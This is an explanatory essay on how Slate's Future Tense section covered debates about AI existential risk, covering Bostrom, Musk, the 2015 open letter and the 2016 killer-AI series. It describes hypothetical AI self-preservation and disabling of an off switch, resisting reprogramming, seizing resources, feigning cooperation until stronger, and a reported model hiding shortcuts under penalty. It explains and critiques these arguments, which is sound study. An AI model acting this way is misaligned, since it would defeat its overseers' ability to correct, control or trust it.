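# How Slate's Future Tense covered the debate over dangerous AI

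## What Future Tense was and how it approached technology

Future Tense was a section of Slate, the American online magazine, about new technologies and their effects on society. Slate ran it with New America, a think tank in Washington, D.C., and Arizona State University (ASU). The three began with public events in 2010 and later added daily articles. Alongside pieces on privacy, social media and synthetic biology, the section published opposing articles on whether artificial intelligence could one day wipe out humanity or escape human control. The debate intensified after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, again during a month of articles on "killer A.I." in April 2016, and again after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

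In this debate, a superintelligence is a machine far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A terrible war from which the survivors could fully recover would not qualify. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves intend and value, which is difficult because people usually state their goals incompletely. For example, if a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour, some will learn to hang up on customers with difficult problems. They finish more calls, but those customers get no help. People who fear superintelligence have in mind a machine that pursues its stated target with far more ingenuity than any call-centre worker, and that nobody is able to stop.

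### Three partners and an editor

The partnership began after Joel Garreau, known for several books and his work at the *Washington Post*, joined ASU as a professor in 2010 while also holding a fellowship at New America. According to *Future Tense*, an ASU News article from about ten years later, Garreau noticed that the two institutions looked at technology in much the same way. He raised this with Andrés Martinez, who led the fellowship programme and later became editorial director of Future Tense. New America was already discussing a possible joint venture with Slate, which gave the partnership a potential publisher.

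In *Partnership aims to study technology, public policy*, a report on the launch in ASU's student newspaper, The State Press, Garreau said that New America needed people to feed the project and that ASU was "hungry to get recognition, especially in Washington". The report gave the debut date as 24 May. Slate provided the readers, and Garreau called it the "media megaphone partner" in a later State Press article, *Future Tense 'leaps gap' between technology, society*. David Plotz, Slate's editor at the time, hoped the magazine would become the place where leaders and engaged citizens went to learn about the policy questions that new technology raises.

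At first the events mattered most. Garreau wanted to reach "heavy hitters" in Congress, the White House, the military and the national press, and the organisers modelled the evenings on talk shows because, as he told The State Press, "We put a premium on keeping people awake." Slate ran articles to go with each event, and these did well enough that it gave Future Tense its own channel, probably in August 2011. By the autumn of 2012 the partners had held more than 30 events, and the channel was averaging 2 million viewers a month, according to another university article, ASU News' *Future Tense*.

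Outside money helped Future Tense at the start. The University of Minnesota's grant record *Future Tense* lists $250,000 from the Nathan Cummings Foundation for the year from 18 February 2010, three months before the debut, with ASU law scholar Gary Marchant as principal investigator. It is less clear what the partners paid one another in later years, since neither ASU News nor New America (2022), where the heads of the two institutions look back on their work together, covers this.

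Torie Bosch edited the section for most of its time at Slate. Before joining New America to run Future Tense, she had been an associate editor at the magazine, running its medical and religion departments, according to a staff biography, New America's *Torie Bosch*. After 11 years, she moved to the health-news site STAT in March 2023, and ASU advertised for a successor at $130,000 to $160,000 a year. According to the advertisement, which Ahmed (2023) reposted in *Arizona State University seeks a Future Tense editor*, the new editor would sit on Slate's editorial team, be paid by the university, and work with ASU's editorial director to keep the section connected to the university's academic units and New America's policy programmes.

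Roush (2023), in *STAT News hires Bosch as opinion editor*, calls Future Tense an "editorially independent partnership", and that may well be right. The editor's ASU salary is no evidence that anyone there dictated what to print about AI or anything else. But those duties gave the editor a standing reason to commission from one particular pool of writers. That pool included many scholars of law, policy and culture, and its members were likely to ask about rules and institutions before the inner workings of a hypothetical machine.

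Slate has since dropped out, though there was little sign of this in early 2023. Slate and ASU had just started a second joint section, State of Mind, on mental health. In May, ASU News' *ASU-Slate publication catches attention of Hollywood movie makers* (2023) reported that Ben Stiller would direct a film of one of the Future Tense stories, and still described the fiction series as a partnership with Slate and New America. Ed Finn, who founded ASU's Center for Science and the Imagination, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* of bringing the series to that policy journal in 2024. An event announcement, Issues in Science and Technology's *How Can Science Fiction Help Design Better Science and Tech Policies?*, names only the journal and the ASU center as partners on the fiction. ASU keeps a Future Tense website with commentary,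 stories and events, and calls Future Tense as a whole "a project of Arizona State University". In these accounts, neither ASU nor the journal gives a date or a reason for Slate's departure.

New America also seems to have dropped Future Tense, which its website once listed in the menu of programmes but left out of a later menu. The think tank and ASU still work together on security. Their second venture was a Center on the Future of War, which included a master's degree, and ASU now continues that work through its Future Security Initiative. The partnership funds two to four fellows a year at New America, according to the Future Security Initiative's *People*.

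### Who wrote the articles

Several kinds of writer contributed to Future Tense. Slate hired bloggers of its own, and in September 2013 it advertised for one who would produce at least three posts a day and have "sharp opinions" about the news, in a notice that a New York University programme reposted as NYU ITP's *[GIG] Tech Blogger, Slate* (2013). In a copy of the section's front page archived on 6 November 2014, Slate's *Future Tense* (2014), four of the seven newest items were by Lily Hay Newman, on subjects including Amazon's new talking speaker and government requests for Facebook data. The newest items also included Marvin Ammori's argument that a federal proposal on net neutrality "should never fly".

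Academics wrote a small share of the channel's pieces. In the academic year 2011–12, 13 faculty members and students from ASU wrote 43 articles or posts, according to ASU News. A blogger writing three posts every working day would exceed that in about three weeks. Academics were probably more important to the channel than their share of the pieces, because a good part of the editor's job was coaxing arguments out of people who did not write for a living. Contributors did not need to be eminent. Jathan Sadowski, a graduate student at ASU, wrote more than 20 stories during an eight-week internship, and afterwards could email or call with an idea and find out whether it was worth writing up. About ten years after the channel began, ASU News reported that 120 people from ASU had contributed. Policy analysts from New America, freelance journalists and novelists also wrote for it.

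So an article in Future Tense gave the view of whoever signed it. The section could publish a philosopher who dismissed the danger from AI, and a week later a computer scientist who took it seriously, without endorsing either. The editors were responsible for choosing what to commission. Bosch told The State Press that surprising arguments set Slate apart, by which she meant arguments that approached a familiar subject from an angle its readers had not considered. That preference has no fixed politics. A writer can surprise readers by arguing that there is a serious case behind the killer robot jokes when everyone is making them, or that the warnings are overblown once the newspapers are full of them. An editor who followed this taste for a decade would publish articles that contradict one another, whatever she thought herself.

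For the fiction series, ASU's center commissions a writer to imagine a near future and then asks an expert to respond in an essay. The center launched the series in April 2016, the same month as the killer-AI series, with Paolo Bacigalupi's robot story "Mika Model". The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote the response, and said the story had revealed a connection in robotics law that had never occurred to him. The format has continued since the move to Issues in Science and Technology, where the recent titles in *All Stories* include one about a glitchy combat AI, published with a response called "The Algorithmic Fog of War".

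### A guide that avoided predictions

Slate described Future Tense as "the citizen's guide to the future" in *What Is Future Tense?* (2012), a short statement of the section's purpose. The section focused more on the long-run power of technologies to change how people live than on the latest gadgets. It examined what new inventions mean for the environment, for how people relate to one another and for "what it means to be human", and whether anyone can govern technology "democratically and ethically". The statement names robotics, synthetic biology, augmented reality and space exploration, but not artificial intelligence.

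The omission fits what the founders cared about in 2010. Garreau's main theme was that technology had moved from changing the world around people to changing their minds, bodies and children, which meant that humans might engineer their own species. Machines that might surpass their makers were a different subject, which came to the section later and from outside. Garreau also asked a general question about new technology, which he described to ASU News as "how we can govern technologies that barely exist yet". That question applies to AI too, since superintelligence is a very clear example of such a technology.

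Garreau described himself as allergic to prediction, and held that the only certain thing about the future was that it would not be a straight-line projection from the present. Years later, New America made a similar point when it introduced Futurography, the series in which Future Tense explained one technology each month. It said that many expected breakthroughs never arrive, and that some that change everything seem to come from nowhere.

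This advice is sensible for journalists but awkward to apply to existential risk. How much effort the world should put into preventing a catastrophe depends partly on how likely it is, so a writer who declines to forecast leaves out a large part of the case for or against that effort. Garreau's remark about straight lines counts against anyone who extends a curve of computer power to predict the year machines will take over, and equally against anyone who concludes from the clumsy programs of 2014 that their successors will stay clumsy.

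Garreau told The State Press that people produce dystopian scenarios because they lack imagination, and that he was more interested in surprises than in "how the things can fall apart". Contributors were free to disagree, and the novelist Ramez Naam did so in a piece for the section, "Don't Diss Dystopias", on the value of science fiction's warnings. Another article, listed among the work of the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Future Tense*, opens with the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, calls them "pure science fiction", and adds that the machines would take everyone's jobs and wreck the economy first. The joke implies that the nearer, duller harm deserves the attention, but this argument is incomplete because a nearer harm doesn't make a later one less likely.

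Finn's essay is more careful on this point. He complains that popular ideas of AI still tend toward autonomous killers and godlike supermachines. He allows that "perhaps these threats loom on the horizon", but objects that the public has lost sight of more immediate concerns, such as the software that already sifts job candidates and evaluates loan applications. He finds talk of "existential threats" an inadequate way to describe such systems, along with the sceptic's put-down that they are "glorified autocomplete". Finn doesn't estimate how likely the larger danger is. His complaint is about how a society divides its attention, and a reader could accept it and still think that a small number of people should work on the more distant threats.

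## Bostrom, Musk and the first open letter, 2014–15

In September 2014, Slate published an excerpt from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that made the case for working on the distant threat. The headline was "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. AI was already business news. That year Google bought the research company DeepMind and set up a safety and ethics board, and Facebook created an AI laboratory, according to Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. A MetaFilter discussion thread of 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), linked to the excerpt and to reviews of the book in The Economist, the Financial Times, The Guardian and other publications.

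The website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, has the opening of a Slate article with a different headline, *Robots Aren't Out to Get You. You Should Be Terrified of Them Anyway*. This copy names no author, but its headline and text make Bostrom's argument, so it is almost certainly the same article. It opens by rejecting two popular stories about superintelligence. In the hopeful one, a sufficiently clever machine would come to know and care about human values. In the frightening one, it would want to wipe people out, from revenge or a desire to survive. Bostrom objects that both stories give the machine a human character, "projecting human emotions onto an entity that is fundamentally alien".

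Bostrom argues that a machine could be less like us than an alien would be. In another passage copied by the blog Afflictor, he points out that a green, scaly visitor from space would have evolved, and so would probably care about food, injury, predators and perhaps its reputation. A machine need not care about any of these. Its sole final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to make paper clips. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than a humane one, because a programmer can easily write code that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but would struggle to write code that reliably measures human flourishing. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), he devised the paper clip example, which has become a running joke about AI, to expose the habit of picturing superintelligent machines as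 very clever maths nerds.

### From paper clips to catastrophe

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) works through the same ideas at greater length. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of this skill can in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

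The philosophical dispute behind this goes back at least to David Hume, who held that a belief without a desire moves nobody to act, and Immanuel Kant, who thought reason itself could tell us what to do. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) puts these two at the centre of the debate about beliefs and values. Someone on Kant's side might expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover morality and then obey it. Bostrom draws on Hume, but his argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate those who hold them, a machine could have stronger desires that override them, or could plan very well without forming such beliefs. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man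 may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that an intelligent machine with a ridiculous or inhuman goal is possible. It leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024), a sceptical look back at Bostrom's book, describes the idea of an AI takeover as based on this thesis, but the thesis is only half the argument. Bostrom also needs a reason for such a machine to interfere with people, because a superintelligence that cared only about counting sand might do so harmlessly.

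Bostrom denies in Slate that a superintelligence would value survival for its own sake, but he still expects it to resist a shutdown. His reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that certain subgoals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible might be able to make a million, but face a one-in-ten chance that its owners will switch it off before it starts. Its expected output is then 900,000. Disabling the switch would take work that could have made 1,000 paper clips, but would raise the expected output to 999,000. A machine that ranks its plans by paper clips alone will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no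 fear of death or dislike of its owners.

The other subgoals follow similarly. If the owners reprogrammed the machine to make staples, the world would end up with fewer paper clips, so the machine has a reason to stop them. More metal, energy and computing power would let it make more paper clips. Humans might get in the way, and they are made of matter it could use. While the machine is weak, its best plan may be to cooperate with its owners and make itself useful. Bostrom warns against taking comfort from this cooperation, because it would end as soon as the machine expected to do better without them.

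Setting a modest target does not necessarily help either. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a machine that has to make just 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it may calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that it has succeeded, and another count would raise that probability slightly. If its goal includes no penalty for using time, power and equipment, it will count again and keep acquiring resources for better checks. Even a small penalty would make it stop at some point, but its designers would have to think of the penalty beforehand and get it right.

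On the day of the MetaFilter thread, one reader objected that chess programs already play better than people and yet don't kill anyone or copy themselves, because their makers designed them only to play chess. This is a good objection, and it shows where the convergence thesis applies. A chess program chooses only among moves on a board, so it can't choose to stop its owner from unplugging it. Bostrom's argument concerns machines that can plan across the wider world and so could take the possibility of being unplugged into account.

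Probably nobody would want a paper-clip maximiser, but the same trouble arises with goals that sound sensible. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at ASU, compares a superintelligence to a genie that does what we asked and not what we wished we had asked. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book for the journal Futures, Brundage (2015) repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Brundage's account of the two theses agrees with Bostrom's, and he adds that orthogonality matters little unless combined with convergence.

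But the argument rests mainly on an assumption about power. To threaten humanity, a paper-clip machine must be able to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, and neither thesis shows that a machine could get into that position. Bostrom argues that one could in other chapters of the book, where he treats the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. At some "crossover point," the machine would begin to supply most of the effort. If the effort then grows in step with the machine's intelligence while the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. If the difficulty rises in step as well, intelligence increases only at a steady rate. The speed of growth therefore depends on how hard each further improvement is, which nobody knew in 2014.

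Brundage reports three doubts about a rapid takeover. The economist Robin Hanson saw intelligence as a collection of many separate mental tools, with no single place to improve it, so he could not see how one project would outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studied the future of AI, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might limit machine intelligence, which would also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. Brundage concludes that the book "hardly settles the issue", but he still thinks it demolishes the view that the risks can safely be ignored.

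That verdict seems right, and it is milder than the headline. A reader would need some idea of how probable the catastrophe is to be terrified, and orthogonality and convergence don't provide one. They do remove the easy reassurance that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind.

### Musk's demon and Elkus's reply

Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, did more than any reviewer to spread the worry. In 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* reprints the message. In October someone at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium asked him whether he planned to enter the field. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares AI research to satanic ritual*, he replied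 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He then said that with AI "we're summoning the demon". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* adds that he thought HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

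Headlines repeated Musk's demon comparison, including Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014), while his suggestion about regulation got much less attention. The comparison is half right about Bostrom's argument. A demon hates people, and Bostrom had rejected that story about AI in Slate about six weeks earlier. But Musk also described overconfidence about control, which is very much Bostrom's subject. He spoke of the man in the stories who has his pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, and then said, "Didn't work out," as quoted in Emerj's *This Might Be the Real Tragedy About Elon Musk’s Fears*.

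Slate soon published a reply by Adam Elkus, a writer on technology and security. Elkus thought that such talk could lead to bad regulation, but that its worst effect might be on a public that already finds computers a chore at best and bewildering at worst. The Subrealism blog post *don't fear artificial intelligence?* (2014) reproduces the closing paragraphs, in which Elkus argues that many people suffer from "learned helplessness", the psychologists' term for giving up on control after repeatedly failing to get it. In this account, when a famous engineer talks about demons, they learn to fear the machine instead of learning how it works. They then make poorer choices about their own devices and about public policy, and the gap grows between the people who build self-driving cars and the people who ride in them. Elkus compares Musk to the village elder in an old horror film who sends the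 crowd up to the castle with pitchforks.

Elkus is partly right. People who think of AI as sorcery probably won't ask useful questions about it, and Musk's choice of words didn't explain the problem. But Elkus offers no evidence here that frightening language makes people more helpless, and it could have the opposite effect. Someone who hears a warning may read the book, and Musk's own alarm led him to pay for research the following January.

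More importantly, Elkus is writing about the effects of alarm, which don't tell us whether the alarm is justified. If someone shouts "fire" in a crowded theatre, people may be hurt in the rush whether or not there is a fire. In these paragraphs Elkus never disputes that a very intelligent machine could have an inhuman goal, or that it would have reasons to resist control. Elkus objects to "science fiction like Skynet", the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films, but Bostrom didn't rely on Skynet either. Elkus even concedes that Musk is right about one thing, that AI "can't be left purely to the programmers". A reader could accept the whole complaint about Musk's language and still believe everything in Bostrom's excerpt.

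Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, offered a better test of the premises that December, in an essay reposted in The Dragon's Tales' *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014). He objects that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", since it assumes that a smart computer will have a will of its own and create its own goals. IBM's Watson, for example, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without knowing that it had won. The objection is strong against Hollywood but only partly succeeds against Bostrom, whose paper-clip machine pursues the goal its makers gave it. Bostrom's argument does require a machine that acts on its plans without waiting for approval, and people could decline to build that kind. His book considers one alternative, an "oracle" that only answers questions, but Brundage reports that most of the intuitively appealing safeguards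 in the book turn out to be surprisingly dangerous.

Elkus wrote about AI safety again in a 2016 article for Future Tense. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) criticised the article in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016).

### The open letter and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit, invited about 70 researchers to a private conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico at the start of January 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the open letter that came out of it, is mild. It reports steady progress in AI, raises the prospect of ending disease and poverty, and calls for more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". It does not call for a pause in AI development, unlike the letter FLI organised in 2023. Bostrom, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed it, but so did Etzioni and Yann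 LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, so evidently people could think the fears overblown and still want this research.

Cecilia Tilli also signed the letter, and explained why in an article for Slate that March. The article's original web address, preserved in a repost, includes the words "future_tense", so it certainly belonged to the section. Bostrom's excerpt and Elkus's reply probably did too, but the copies credit only Slate. Tilli had ties to others in the debate. A photograph in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of Bostrom's institute by one of its researchers, shows Tilli at a whiteboard session with Bostrom and his colleagues.

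According to Tilli (2015), in *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, the letter makes three claims:

- AI research aims above all to build intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in an environment at or above human level.
- The research is advancing very quickly and could bring unprecedented benefits, so the emphasis should be on useful AI and not simply on greater capacity.
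- AI could also be extremely damaging, so people must take great care to avoid the pitfalls while reaping the benefits.

Each is a little stronger than the letter itself. The letter describes research on systems that perceive and act "in some environment" and doesn't mention human level. It says that progress is steady, where Tilli says very quick, and refers to "potential pitfalls", where Tilli refers to extreme damage. Tilli then contrasted the letter with the alarming headlines it had produced. Mashable's headline had Musk and Hawking warning of "Artificial Intelligence Dangers", and Live Science's was "Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn". Tilli also quoted similar headlines from New Scientist and Wired.

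Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had attacked this kind of coverage in January, and far more angrily. It criticized CNET and the BBC, complained that neither had interviewed anyone behind the letter, and told readers that many journalists "are lying to you". Its reporter interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, who said that one purpose was to calm the hysteria about superintelligence and draw attention to nearer problems. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence.

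Popular Science was right about the letter's tone but went too far in treating the larger fear as an invention of the press. The research document that accompanied the letter had a section on superintelligence. After Musk promised $10 million for safety research and talked about outcomes from which civilization might not recover, the magazine added a note admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on the danger. Brundage notes that $1.5 million of the money was meant for a center led by Bostrom.

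Tilli, by contrast, objected to the panic but still took the risk seriously. In the later paragraphs, which Afflictor excerpts, the article moves from present-day "narrow" AI, which does particular tasks, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of what people can. Narrow AI raises questions about who pays when a driverless car causes an accident, and whether armed drones should have full autonomy. AGI might help end poverty and disease, or might bring mass unemployment, extreme inequality and a dangerous imbalance of power. Tilli calls human extinction "only the most radical" of the risks.

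Tilli argues that people disagreed so widely about AGI because they mix up forecasts of when it will arrive with forecasts of what it will do, so "This is not happening any time soon" turns into "AGI presents no risks". This is the article's best point, because a danger fifty years off is still a danger, and if the precautions take forty years to work out, that work has to start soon. Brundage found the same mistake in the many opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk by listing the limitations of current AI. Bostrom, though, claimed that making AGI safe might be hard enough to justify starting decades early.

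Tilli is less convincing on how much anyone should do. Tilli writes that even a "remote possibility" of catastrophe deserves investigation, and calls the assumption that nothing bad will happen "negligent wishful thinking". A remote possibility of extinction is enough to justify spending a few million dollars on research, but it doesn't settle whether there should be ten researchers or ten thousand. Selman was impatient with talk of superintelligence, but he told Popular Science that the subject was a job for "a few people". He and Tilli may not have disagreed much about how much research was needed in 2015.

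Tilli also used a statistic somewhat loosely. The article cites two Oxford colleagues, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, for the estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs had a high probability of automation by 2050. Sandberg calls this a widely misunderstood claim, and gives it as 47 per cent of jobs that "may be at risk". Saying that machines could take over a job is different from predicting that employers will automate it by a certain year.

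Neither Tilli nor Bostrom says much about what governments or companies should do. Brundage makes this his main complaint about *Superintelligence*. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but says little about which technologies belong in each group or how to do either. He wants AI projects to collaborate but doesn't explain how to get competing companies to do so. Brundage suggests that designing and governing AI more democratically may be important now, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

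## The April 2016 series on killer AI and the rebuttal it drew

In April 2016, Future Tense spent a month on whether AI might kill people. It was part of the monthly Futurography series, which New America described as "a hybrid of journalism and digital learning". The articles covered the state of the science, who was leading it, and the ethical and policy disputes. Readers could also attend an event and, at the end, take a quiz on their "preparedness for the future".

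### Fifteen items on AI

The series index, Future Tense's *Futurography*, lists 15 items for April. Six concern superintelligence or how a machine's mind and values might differ from ours: an introduction titled "What's the Deal With Artificial Intelligence Killing Humans?", a warning against comparing AI with human intelligence, an article on what safety researchers worry about, an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the two articles that FLI attacked. There is one item on battlefield robots, one on how to tell whether an AI is sentient, and a legal article on whether a killing by a robot is murder or product liability. The short story is "Mika Model". In the extract in the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Future Tense Fiction Book Launch*, its narrator can't decide what to call what he or she is looking at: "The girl, the robot … this thing". The other five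 items are a cheat sheet, an event about the *Terminator* films, the quiz, a reader survey and an article on what readers thought.

So the speculative danger got far more space than the weapons armies were already developing, and jobs and biased software appear in none of the titles. The editors covered nearer problems in other months, which left April free for killer AI. February's subject was algorithms, with articles on government software and how to hold officials accountable for it, and drones and self-driving cars followed in May and June. The editors also made full use of the film imagery that several of their contributors disliked, and in the quiz they asked readers how much they knew about "Killer A.I."

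The month's coverage included more than one side. *The Threats That Artificial Intelligence Researchers Actually Worry About* covered safety researchers. A passage reposted by the futurist Gerd Leonhard (2016) says these researchers see "no reason to believe that we will be able to control" superintelligent systems, and think that the sooner people start working on scenarios such as an AI seizing all resources, the better. Having no reason to expect control is enough to justify the research, even though it does not mean disaster is likely.

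### Does a dangerous machine need feelings?

The science writer Michael Chorost thought that the researchers were worrying about the wrong kind of machine. His article, "Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve", rests on three premises:

1. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to want something.
2. Nothing can want anything unless it can feel.
3. An AI that wants things will learn morality, because people will reward it for behaving well and punish it for behaving badly.

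If all three are true, we are safe from machines without feelings because they have no motive to harm us, and from machines with feelings because they will learn not to.

Chorost's example is an AI that covers the Earth in solar panels. As excerpted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?*, he says the machine would have to want the panels and, when people resisted, to imagine countermeasures and want to carry them out too. He says today's computers "can't even want to keep existing", and he thinks computer scientists have no idea how to change that.

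Conn, who wrote FLI's rebuttal of 26 April, replies that what a machine "wants" depends on its programming. Microsoft Office marks misspelled words without any desire for good spelling, and a robot ordered to reach a destination will find a way round an obstacle without needing any emotional attachment to arriving. Conn's best example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A spellchecker does nothing to stop someone from closing the document, so it is weak evidence of how a machine would respond to resistance. AlphaGo meets resistance at every move from an opponent trying to beat it, and it finds a reply. Within the game, it does what Chorost says only a creature with desires could do.

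Chorost's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "want", which can mean to crave something or to choose whatever actions will bring it about. If he means craving, his first premise is false, because a machine could choose harmful actions without craving anything. If he means choosing, his second premise is false, because AlphaGo chooses without feeling. Russell had already written, in a passage reproduced in Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), that the main worry is how good machines will be at making decisions, not any "spooky emergent consciousness".

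Conn is less convincing about power. Chorost had pointed out that even a superintelligent mind would need time and resources to invent technologies that could destroy humanity. Conn agrees, but says it might do this without anyone realising. As for how, Conn says, "We don't know." That is honest, but Conn is assuming an ability that Bostrom needed whole chapters to argue for.

Along with the third premise, Chorost proposes putting robots into a "lethally complex" environment that destroys the ineffective ones and lets the successful ones build more of themselves, passing on their strategies. After many generations the robots might begin to have sensations, and he thinks moral intuitions could follow. These would start with "energy is good, no energy is bad" and might later include reciprocity and an aversion to harming kin.

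The blogger behind SelfAwarePatterns agreed with Chorost about wanting but found this plan "dangerously naive". Evolution has produced human-level intelligence only once, much as it has produced very few animals with trunks, and nothing guarantees that a second run would produce it, let alone morality. The survivors might have the morals of a shark, which eats its siblings in the womb. "Energy is good, no energy is bad" is also less a moral intuition than an interest in staying switched on, which is what Bostrom feared a machine would acquire. Chorost's environment would kill off any robot that failed to protect itself, and so would breed this interest into the rest.

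Chorost relies on people to correct such robots, since a machine with wants would face "punishments from us for behaving badly". Conn answers that every child knows one of the best ways to stay out of trouble is not to get caught, and that punishment might antagonise a machine or teach it to deceive us. In October 2026 Google reported that, in a small training run, a penalty on a model's written reasoning cut its talk of shortcuts by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent (safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). This partly supports Conn, because it suggests that a penalty can make a machine less open about its conduct without improving it. It doesn't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote, not to the shortcuts themselves, whereas Chorost had in mind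 punishment for bad behaviour. But people can only punish the bad behaviour they find out about, so he would still need some way to stop his robots from learning to hide it.

His last argument is that humans have become less violent over time, and he expects AIs to climb the same "escalator of reason" because they will have to bargain for goods in an economy that humans dominate. Conn asks how we are supposed to survive the early, violent stage. The argument also works only while humans dominate the economy. A machine that needs people's goods and is vulnerable to their resistance has good reasons to behave, but these weaken as it grows more powerful. The people who feared superintelligence were worried about a machine that no longer needed to bargain.

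### Whose values should a machine learn?

If a machine's goals come from its makers, as Conn says, somebody has to decide what those goals should be. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had drafted the 2015 open letter and co-written the standard textbook on AI. He favoured value learning, in which a machine infers human values from evidence about people instead of following a fixed list. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he described one way to do this, called inverse reinforcement learning. The program observes behaviour and works out what score that behaviour is meant to raise, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is given the score and works out how to raise it. For example, a household robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, add hot water and milk, and then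 look happy should conclude that coffee is part of what this person values in the morning. Russell added that books, films and the web contain an enormous amount of evidence too, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

Adam Elkus, who had criticised Musk's talk of demons in 2014, thought this missed the point. In *How to Be Good*, Elkus (2016) wrote that social scientists had concluded twenty years earlier that intelligent machines will always reflect the communities around them, so the real question is "which humans ought to decide those values". He cited the psychologist Joseph Henrich and two colleagues, who had shown that findings about human behaviour from rich Western democracies often don't hold elsewhere. He also asked whether a machine could learn about American race relations by watching *The Birth of a Nation*, the silent film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan.

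Conn accused Elkus of taking snippets of the Quanta interview out of context and of fabricating a position for Russell. Her main evidence is a talk at the physics laboratory CERN in January 2016, where Russell listed among the "obvious difficulties" the fact that values differ across individuals and cultures. The interview itself is stronger evidence against Elkus. In the extract in the Association for Psychological Science's *How to Be Good*, Elkus raises the differences between cultures, writes "Not to fear, Russell counters", and quotes Russell as saying that machines should err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict. But when Quanta asked Russell about differences in values, his first words were "That's an intrinsic problem." He then said that "you could say" machines should do nothing in such cases, and added, "That might be difficult." Elkus left out all three remarks, which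 made a doubtful suggestion look like a confident answer.

Two days after Elkus's article, Slate published Jacob Brogan's interview with Russell, which *Digital Genies* (Brogan, 2016) summarises. Russell describes a machine that learns values gradually and "explicitly acknowledges its own uncertainty" about them. He says that what people say they want is usually related to their true objectives but often wrong. The machine should therefore act only when it has enough evidence that one action is clearly better than another, and until then "its main activity should just be to find out".

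Uncertainty about what its owner wants can make a machine safer. Imagine a robot that is 90 per cent sure its owner would like a pile of old newspapers thrown away. Throwing them away gains 1 point if the robot is right, but loses 50 if they are keepsakes. The expected value is 0.9 minus 5, or −4.1, so the robot should leave them alone or ask. If the annoyance of being asked subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 0.8 and is the best choice. A robot that was certain about the newspapers would value throwing them away at 1 and asking at 0.9, so it would never ask. The same reasoning applies to an off switch. An uncertain robot would treat its owner reaching for the switch as evidence that it was about to make a mistake, while a certain robot would treat it only as an obstacle. This protection lasts only as long as the robot remains unsure about the right things. If it became certain of something false,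 it would resist correction as stubbornly as Bostrom's paper clip machine.

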